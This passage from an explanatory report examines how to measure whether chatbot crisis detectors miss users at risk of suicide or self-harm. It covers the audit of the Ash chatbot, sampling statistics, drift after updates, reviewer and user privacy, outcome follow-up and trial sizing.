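Content moderators face a similar problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but removed only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

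Wei and colleagues also tested ways to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed. A language model scored the remaining comments, which the researchers divided by score into equal-sized groups. They checked a few comments from each group, then checked more, mostly from the groups where the answers varied most. The best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. A poor scoring model would have made the estimate less precise but not biased, because people still decided which comments counted as toxic.

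The benefit can be larger. In a Reserve Bank of Australia simulation described in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), stratified sampling reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 for a classifier whose true recall was 0.95.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also sample more heavily from the cases most likely to be errors within each group. For a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. For a model that predicted credit defaults, the gain was only about 40%.

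These methods work well when the score helps locate the errors. But many missed crises may have very low scores, because warning signs can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", as OpenAI puts it. A method guided by the detector's score would almost never select Joel's first message, for example, and if it did, the very large weight on that one message would make the estimate unstable.

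### The audit of Ash

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for missed cases in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company, so it was largely auditing its own product.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can recognise a risk and give crisis resources in its reply. A separate safety classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner with crisis resources, followed by closer monitoring of the chatbot for up to five turns.

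The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An AI judge examined each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. When the judge found such signs but the classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
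| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians, so missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them, so the whole system failed to provide resources in only three. The three failures are closer to what users experienced. The 80 misses measure how often users depended on the chatbot alone, without the banner or the extra monitoring. If an update made the chatbot worse at recognising risk, the classifier would not protect users in cases like these.

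All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicide risk. One user typed only "SH" in the last message of a conversation. Another promised the chatbot that they would contact someone, but received no helpline number until two conversations later. In the third case, the chatbot helped a user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later thanked it. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases. In the second and third, the chatbot seems to have detected the distress but did not respond as the audit required, so these were probably not failures of detection.

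The paper reports the three failures as 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Both denominators include conversations without any risk, so neither figure is the share of real cases that the system failed. At most 536 of the 800 were real (the 80 that clinicians confirmed plus the 456 they didn't check), so the system failed in at least about 0.6% of the real cases among them.

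By the same count, the classifier caught at most 456 of 536, or 85%. But the audit still has verification bias, because nobody looked for cases that the judge had missed. Clinicians never saw conversations in which both the judge and the classifier failed to recognise a user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that their figure is therefore a lower bound. Even so, this first version of the paper describes the system as having "high sensitivity to suicide risk", which an audit cannot establish unless clinicians read a random sample of conversations.

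A later version of the paper adds such a sample. In a blinded review, clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six cases. The AI judge had flagged all six, along with five of the 594 others, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. The later version also describes the 0.38% more carefully, as a rate within the audit's pipeline.

With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.50% on the failure rate per conversation. Only 1% of the conversations involved a crisis, so this does not mean that the system fails at most one in 200 people in crisis. In 20,000 conversations, the limit would allow for 100 failures alongside about 200 successes.

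Only the six cases provide evidence about sensitivity. A system that caught 54% of crises would catch all six 2.5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The same interval applies to the AI judge.

The random sample also suggests that the classifier caught fewer than 85% of cases. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, 20,000 contain about 200, and the classifier missed at least 80 of those, so its sensitivity would be no higher than 60%. This estimate is very rough, because it assumes that both parts of the audit used the same definition of a case and it relies on only six cases. If the true rate were 2.2%, the top of its confidence interval, the classifier's sensitivity could be just over 80%.

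### Rarer cases on a general chatbot

People use Ash to talk about their mental health, so even a sample of 600 conversations contained six cases. On a general chatbot, the share of conversations that involve a crisis is probably lower than the 0.15% that OpenAI estimated for weekly users, so a sample of that size could easily contain none.

The next table is for a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of crises and has a specificity of 99%. It lists how many randomly chosen unflagged conversations clinicians would have to read, without finding a missed crisis, to show that sensitivity is at least 80%.

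| Conversations with a crisis | Crises found per million conversations | Unflagged conversations to read |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 250 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 8,800 |
| 0.05% | 450 | 26,400 |

These are minimum numbers. If a detector's true sensitivity is 90%, there is only about a one in four chance that a sample of this size would contain none of the crises it misses. For an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is at least 80%, the sample has to be nearly five times as large. At a rate of 0.15%, that is about 42,000 conversations, which would take 3,500 hours to read at five minutes each.

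Reviewers can find missed cases with much less work by targeting the conversations most likely to contain them. These include conversations that an AI judge from a different model family rates as worrying, and earlier conversations of users whom the detector flagged later. If Joel had returned on Wednesday and disclosed a plan, the developer would have good reason to read Sunday's conversation. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) similarly uses a classifier's own predictions to choose which cases to label in rare categories. Few earlier methods had addressed this problem when only a very small number of cases could be labelled.

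Suppose an AI judge marks 5,000 of the unflagged conversations as suspicious at the 0.15% rate. Clinicians read 1,000 of these and find 24 crises, which implies 120 missed crises among the 5,000. They would have had to read about 200,000 randomly sampled conversations to find 24. The estimated sensitivity is 1,350 / 1,470, or 92%.

The lower bound on sensitivity remains low, however, because the judge may have missed crises too. If clinicians read another 5,000 of the conversations that neither the detector nor the judge flagged and find no crises, the rest could still contain up to 590, and sensitivity could be as low as 66%. Targeted review can find many of the misses, but ruling out a large number of others still takes a large random sample.

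### Coded language, other languages and age groups

Users sometimes express distress in ways that only they and the chatbot understand. One Ash user had agreed on a code with the chatbot in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and colours stood for the level of risk. When the user later typed only the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis resources.

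A clinician who read only the later messages would have made the same mistake as the classifier, and the audit would have recorded the missed case as a correct pass. Reviewers therefore need to see enough of the earlier conversation to understand what the user means. When they find a new code or slang term, they can search other conversations for it. They should keep those results separate from the random sample, since a search finds only the codes that reviewers already know.

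An overall estimate can also hide poor performance for a small group of users. Suppose 40,000 of the million conversations in the first example are in Portuguese. The 2,000 low-scoring conversations that clinicians read would include about 80 Portuguese ones. If the clinicians found no misses among those 80, the upper limit on the miss rate for Portuguese conversations would be 3 / 80, or nearly 4%, which allows for up to 1,500 misses. If the detector had found 120 real crises in Portuguese, its sensitivity for these users could be as low as 7%, even though the overall floor is 74%.

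The developer can solve this by sampling each important group separately and weighting the results to get an overall estimate. If a sample of 2,000 Portuguese conversations contained no misses, the floor for that group would rise to 67%. The clinicians should be fluent in the language and familiar with the users' culture, because translation can remove indirect signs of distress. A native speaker may also notice subtler signs, as the one in the study by Tsakalidis and colleagues did.

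Before paying for a separate sample, the developer can compare the rate of confirmed crises the detector finds in one language with the rate overall. In this example, it finds 3.0 per 1,000 conversations in Portuguese and 4.8 overall. The lower Portuguese rate could mean that the detector misses a larger share of crises in Portuguese or that fewer Portuguese speakers are in crisis, so it is a reason to look more closely but is not by itself evidence of missed cases.

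Age groups need the same treatment, but the developer may know only the age that a user entered, and some teenagers claim to be adults. Their conversations will count towards the adult results and be missing from the teenage sample. Reviewers can record clues such as mentions of school or parents, but these will miss many teenagers and misclassify some adults.

### Drift after updates

An audit describes the detector, the chatbot and the users at the time of the sample, and any of them can change. An update to the chatbot can affect detection even if the detector stays the same. For example, if the new version asks fewer questions about how users feel, they may disclose less, leaving the detector with less evidence.

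The measuring tools can also change between samples. In the September sample, Ash's AI judge flagged a conversation if any of its four readings found a possible risk. In December, it required at least three. The number of flagged conversations fell from 576 to 224, but this doesn't mean fewer users were at risk. The stricter rule also sent fewer doubtful conversations to clinicians, so finding no failures in December is weaker evidence than it would have been under the September rule.

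OpenAI also warns that its future results may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools change. It estimates that its 2025 updates reduced undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65%. If OpenAI measured this only in conversations its systems had identified, the figure leaves out users whose crisis those systems missed.

Random sampling is a slow way to notice a drop in a detector's sensitivity. Suppose a general chatbot's detector falls from 90% to 80% sensitivity at a base rate of 0.15%. A monthly sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain an average of about 1.5 misses before the drop and three after it. Even without the drop, about one month in five would have three or more misses.

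A fixed test set is much better for this purpose. If the developer runs each new version on the same 400 positive conversations, a fall from 360 detections to 320 is easy to see. But a fixed set becomes outdated as users adopt new slang or use the chatbot for new purposes, so the developer also needs fresh random samples. It can combine these over several months as long as nothing important has changed.

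Developers can monitor some warning signs without labels, such as sudden changes in the share of conversations scoring just below the threshold or in how often the AI judge disagrees with the detector. These changes can indicate when it's worth paying clinicians to read a larger sample, although they can't show that the detector has become worse.

### Privacy and the people who read

Almost no one in a random sample of unflagged conversations is in crisis. In the stratified example, clinicians would read 2,500 private conversations to find five missed cases. A developer should ask users' permission for this, or at least tell them clearly that people may read their conversations and let them refuse. Refusals can bias the results, because people who hide their suicidal thoughts from others may be the most likely to refuse. The developer should publish how many users refuse and not claim that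 the results apply to them.

Removing names isn't enough to make a conversation anonymous. A colleague could recognise Joel from his Thursday shifts, his separation in the spring and his dog. Whoever prepares the transcript can change the day and the animal, but should keep his arrangements for somebody else to take over, since they are part of the evidence. Reviewers should work in a system that prevents copying and records who opened each transcript. The developer should delete the text once it no longer needs to check the labels.

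An outside institution can also hold the data. In the Charité study, participants gave informed consent, and the hospital's researchers managed the data and kept the de-identified dataset from the company involved. This arrangement protects users from the company and makes the results more independent, but the outside institution must keep the data secure.

Reviewers also need protection, because reading a targeted sample may expose them to one account of suicidal thoughts after another. Developers should limit how long reviewers do this work each day, let them skip a conversation without giving a reason, and offer them counselling that does not involve their manager.

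If only one in 6,600 unflagged conversations contains a crisis, someone reviewing a random sample could read for weeks without finding one and stop paying attention. The developer can mix in conversations that clinicians have already labelled as crises and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, the upper limit on crises the AI missed has to rise by a quarter. The added conversations should include indirect signs of distress as well as explicit statements.

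Reviewers may also discover that a user was in serious danger and received no help, so the developer has to decide in advance how to respond. If it has permanently removed every link to the account, nobody can contact the user. One solution is to have a separate person hold a key that reconnects transcripts with accounts, and use it only when a clinician judges that the danger may be continuing. Users should know about this before they agree to let anyone read their conversations. Review also has to happen quickly, because an offer of help is much less useful three weeks after the conversation than the next day.

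## Checking alerts against what happens to people afterwards

Clinicians can judge what Joel wrote, but the transcript ends when he closes the app. To learn whether he was in crisis that night or made an attempt later, someone has to ask him or find a record. Deaths are too rare to wait for, but five other sources can provide evidence within days or months.

| Source | What it can show | Who is missing | Consent |
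|---|---|---|---|
| Optional questionnaire | How users say they felt during the conversation | People who ignore it or hide how they feel | Agreement to answer, once they know who reads the answers |
| Call from a clinician | A trained person's view of the user's state | People who refuse, don't pick up or are too unwell | Explicit and in advance, including when the clinician may call emergency services |
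| Donated chat logs | How a crisis developed, message by message | People who never connect their crisis with the chatbot | The donor's, with protection for anyone the logs mention |
| Linked health records | Treated attempts, admissions and deaths | People who refuse, and attempts that never reach care | Explicit permission to match the account with the records |
| Reviews of known incidents | Whether the detector raised a flag before the harm | Everyone whose harm went unreported | The user's or, after a death, the family's |

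### Questionnaires and calls

The same questionnaire should go to users with flagged conversations and to a random sample of other users, so that nobody can tell from its wording whether the detector flagged them. One precedent is *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021), a study of anonymised conversations from Shout, a British crisis text line, together with surveys that texters had filled in afterwards.

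Koko, a peer-support app, asked flagged users straight away whether the flag was right. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) report in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* that 65.5% of 1,580 flagged users agreed they were in crisis. Another 17.8% called the flag a mistake, and 16.7% had written about someone else. Human coders had judged only about 10% of the detector's flags to be false. But among the users who called the flag a mistake and answered a later follow-up, 40.7% had used the crisis services Koko suggested, so some of them had probably been in crisis.

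The result can also be wrong if users who were in crisis reply at a different rate from those who weren't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flagged users were in crisis, and 30% of them reply, compared with 50% of the other 400. The developer gets 180 replies that confirm a crisis and 200 that don't, so the detector's PPV appears to be 47% when it is actually 60%.

Unflagged users are harder to study this way. In the earlier example of a general chatbot, about one unflagged user in 6,600 was a missed case. If one in 1,000 of the others ticked the wrong box by accident or as a joke, false reports of a crisis would outnumber true ones by more than six to one. On a general chatbot, a questionnaire can therefore identify people to question further, but it can't measure the miss rate by itself.

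A clinician's call can clear up such mistakes and comes closest to establishing the person's state. Researchers also need a plan for responding to what the clinician might hear. *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults* describes a study in which a clinical psychologist assesses participants who report a recent attempt or ask for a call.

The people most at risk may be the hardest to follow up. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) followed psychiatric patients after a suicidal crisis or attempt. Of 76 whose participation had ended, only 27 took part in the final interview. They also cite a study in which unanswered smartphone questions predicted suicide attempts, so a developer can't treat silence as a sign that a user is well.

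### Donated logs, health records and incidents

Donated logs give much more detail but cover far fewer people. The 12,591 messages that Moore and colleagues replayed came from only 18 donors. All 18 reported harm, so their logs can't be used to estimate a detector's false-alarm rate or how common such harm is.

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, proposes a way to connect logs with outcomes. Clinicians would report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would ideally link the reports and transcripts to records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Morrin also recommends asking users about their state soon after a conversation, and about their sleep that night, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind.

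Health records can be checked without anyone having to reply to a message, but they still omit people who refuse permission and any suicide attempt that never leads to treatment.

Incident reviews are useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test, but they can make ordinary behaviour look like a warning sign. For example, if several people who died had asked a chatbot for instructions for looking after a pet, reviewers would need to know how many other users ask for the same thing, since most of those users are probably going on holiday.

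### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Several of these methods involve asking people about suicide, including some who have never mentioned it. Doctors and ethics committees have long worried that asking could plant the idea. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 papers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. One compared 1,172 high-school students who had answered questions about suicide with 1,170 who had not. Two days later, the first group was less distressed.

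Later meta-analyses mostly agree. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts and 29% lower odds of suicidal behaviour. The questions may not have caused the reduction in thoughts, since people who join a study at a bad time often improve anyway. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant difference in suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They call for more trials with a low risk of bias. Together, these reviews give fairly good evidence that asking about suicide does no harm, but only weak evidence that it helps.

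These are averages, and some people feel worse. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, whose suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%. Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed 16 patients, some of whom said repeated smartphone questions had set off or intensified suicidal thoughts, though none said the questions had led them to act. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter responding to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that researchers can never rule out a particular participant dying by suicide after taking part. That is true, but they also can't rule it out for someone they decide not to ask.

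Asking about suicide doesn't seem to harm children either. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes research in which repeated screening of children aged 8 to 12 was not associated with harm.

Most of this research took place in clinics, schools or formal studies, where an adult was usually responsible for the participants, whereas a chatbot user may be alone at two in the morning. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to give users one short, optional questionnaire with crisis contacts on the same screen, but asking them questions every day for months would need a separate trial.

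### How help makes a correct forecast look wrong

Follow-up can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose a detector forecasts suicide attempts among 10,000 users of a mental-health service. It flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom would make an attempt in the next three months without help. Another 100 attempts will occur among the 9,000 it doesn't flag. The service offers help to everyone flagged:

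| Share of attempts that help prevents | Attempts among flagged users | Apparent PPV | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| Half | 50 | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% | 9% |

The detector made the same forecasts in all three rows. In the last row, the help worked so well that flagged users made slightly fewer attempts than unflagged users (1.0% against 1.1%), which makes the detector look worse than chance. Retraining the detector on these outcomes would train it to classify the people it had correctly flagged as safe.

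Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, cites interviews with 155 users of the US veterans' crisis line. Nearly 83% of the suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. They can't know what they would otherwise have done, and the researchers could only interview survivors. But if even a fraction of the callers are right, many correct warnings were followed by no death.

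This problem affects forecasts much more than recognition. A banner on Sunday night can change whether Joel makes an attempt on Tuesday, but not whether he was having suicidal thoughts when he wrote his seventh message. Questionnaires and interviews should therefore cover the time of the conversation as well as the present.

Researchers can't ethically withhold help from flagged users to test the flags, since help is easy to provide and may save some of them. Comparing two forms of help can be acceptable if both groups get at least the usual standard and nobody knows which is better. Such a trial can show which form of help works better, but not how many of the flagged people would have come to harm without any.

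A health service can also introduce an alert in stages. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which more than 50 American behavioural health clinics start using a suicide risk model in random order. Clinics still waiting continue their usual suicide prevention, and all eventually get the model. A chatbot company could introduce a new detector region by region in the same way, with each region keeping the old detector until it gets the new one.

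### What trials and deployed systems have measured

The published studies mostly measure steps between the flag and the outcome. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) measured recognition and staff action at an American telehealth company whose patients can message their clinicians. A statistical model scores messages that contain terms from a crisis list, and crisis specialists read the ones it flags.

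Swaminathan and colleagues' system processed 102,471 messages in October 2022, with a reported sensitivity of 97.5% and a PPV of 66%. The sensitivity appears to leave out crises that the filter discarded. The paper gives two counts of these, 28 and four, which would lower the sensitivity to about 93% and 97% respectively. Specialists dealt with messages in a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of over nine hours before the system existed. A few very long waits can inflate an average, and there was no control group, but the improvement is probably real. The paper leaves effects on patients' health to future work.

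The same system had a specificity of only 12% on an earlier test set, for which the researchers had collected all the messages patients sent in the week before a crisis. In one message, a patient wrote about no longer wanting anything and sensing danger. The message was labeled a non-crisis, so a flag would have counted as a false alarm, but it might better be called an early warning because the patient had a crisis within days.

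Koko's trial measured whether flagged users sought help. All of them saw a list of crisis services. One randomly chosen group was also asked how likely they were to use the services, and those who seemed reluctant could read short answers to common worries, such as whether a helpline would send the police. Only 41.3% of participants answered a follow-up question a few hours later. Among those who did, 48.9% of this group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a service. Participants who didn't answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk. If none of them used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Jaroszewski and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Koko, did not measure whether anyone came to less harm.

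A similar prompt had a less encouraging result in the Netherlands. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 1,222 visitors to a helpline's website, all with severe suicidal thoughts but unlikely to make contact, were randomised to tailored messages or general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-message group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general-advice group, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored-message group did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, so the messages would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only intentions.

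Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, measured how clinicians in American neurology clinics responded to suicide-risk alerts. A model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or higher, the computer showed either a pop-up alert or a note in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the note. They documented an assessment in only about half of the pop-up visits where they had decided to do one.

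The trial also looked for harm but was far too small to detect a difference between the alerts. The model's average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients, but the researchers found none. Help from clinicians can't be the main explanation, because about ten of those attempts were expected in the group with the quiet note, whose clinicians rarely did anything. The model may greatly overestimate risk in neurology patients, or the hospital's records may have missed events. Incomplete records are probably at least part of the explanation, because the researchers also found no recorded episodes of suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than attempts.

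Staff can also agree with a warning and do nothing new. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* describes a study in which four clinical teams received regular lists of their highest-risk patients for six months. They disagreed with only 7% of the predictions, but planned an extra phone call in 5% of cases and an extra visit in 8%.

### How many users a trial of attempts would need

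To test whether a new response to flags reduces suicide attempts, a developer can estimate the number of users with a standard formula:

users per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people with the outcome under the old response, and p₂ is the share under the new one. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the first three rows below, the new response prevents a fifth of attempts. The 0.6% rate within 90 days is what Stumbo and colleagues expect among clinic patients, and the higher rates are assumptions for groups at greater risk.

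| Outcome | Old response | New response | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt within 90 days | 0.6% | 0.48% | 117,000 |
| Attempt within 90 days | 2% | 1.6% | 35,000 |
| Attempt within 90 days | 5% | 4% | 13,500 |
| Use of a crisis service | 40% | 49% | 950 |

These figures count only users whose outcome is known. If 5% of flagged users agreed to let researchers check their health records, researchers would have to ask 700,000 users in order to follow 35,000. A 20% reduction in attempts is also optimistic for a change of wording on a banner, since Ross and colleagues assumed 17% for a programme of follow-up calls. If the new banner prevented only 5% of attempts, the number of users needed in the first row would rise to about two million.

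The trial by Stumbo and colleagues will include about 395,000 patients, with suicide attempts as its main outcome. The protocol lists the smallest detectable change as 1.5 percentage points, but a rate of 0.6% can't fall by that much, so a developer planning a similar study should do its own calculation. A chatbot company can randomise individual users, which requires fewer people than randomising whole clinics because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

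A trial that measures help-seeking needs about a hundredth as many users as one that measures suicide attempts at the 0.6% rate, and it can produce a result the same day. Help-seeking is a weaker endpoint because neither using a service nor avoiding one proves whether someone is safer. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. If Joel ignored the helpline number but rang his sister, a trial that counted only helpline calls would record a failure. A better short-term measure would include contact with friends and family, as well as suicidal thoughts over the next few days.

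### Consent and the duty to respond

The studies above obtained permission in very different ways. Van der Burgt and colleagues showed visitors an information page and asked for their consent. Koko relied on terms of service that allow research, and its users didn't know they were in an experiment. When Koko later offered short courses on the social network Tumblr, a university ethics board advised that the anonymous evaluation of them was not research on human subjects, according to *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*.

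The two hospital trials got permission to proceed without patients' consent. Walsh and colleagues argued that asking for it could prompt clinicians to assess suicide risk, which would spoil the comparison. Stumbo and colleagues argued that asking hundreds of thousands of patients was impractical. An independent safety board will review their trial twice a year and can recommend stopping it.

If a chatbot company only counts clicks, it could reasonably compare two helpline banners after giving users clear notice and a chance to opt out. It should get explicit consent before it contacts anyone or looks at health records. An independent board should be able to stop the study, because the company has a commercial interest in the result.

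Participants also need to know whether anyone will read their answers. Spangenberg and colleagues told patients in advance that nobody would monitor their answers, and the app regularly reminded them of emergency numbers. Chatbot users are used to instant replies, so they may assume someone is reading. If nobody is, the first screen should make this clear, and a user who reports current suicidal thoughts should immediately see crisis contacts and an offer to speak to a person.

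The timing of the request for consent matters too. Joel might agree to anything just after his seventh message, or think the chatbot will help him only if he agrees. It would be fairer to ask when he first sets up the app, remind him of his choice from time to time, and let him withdraw without giving a reason.
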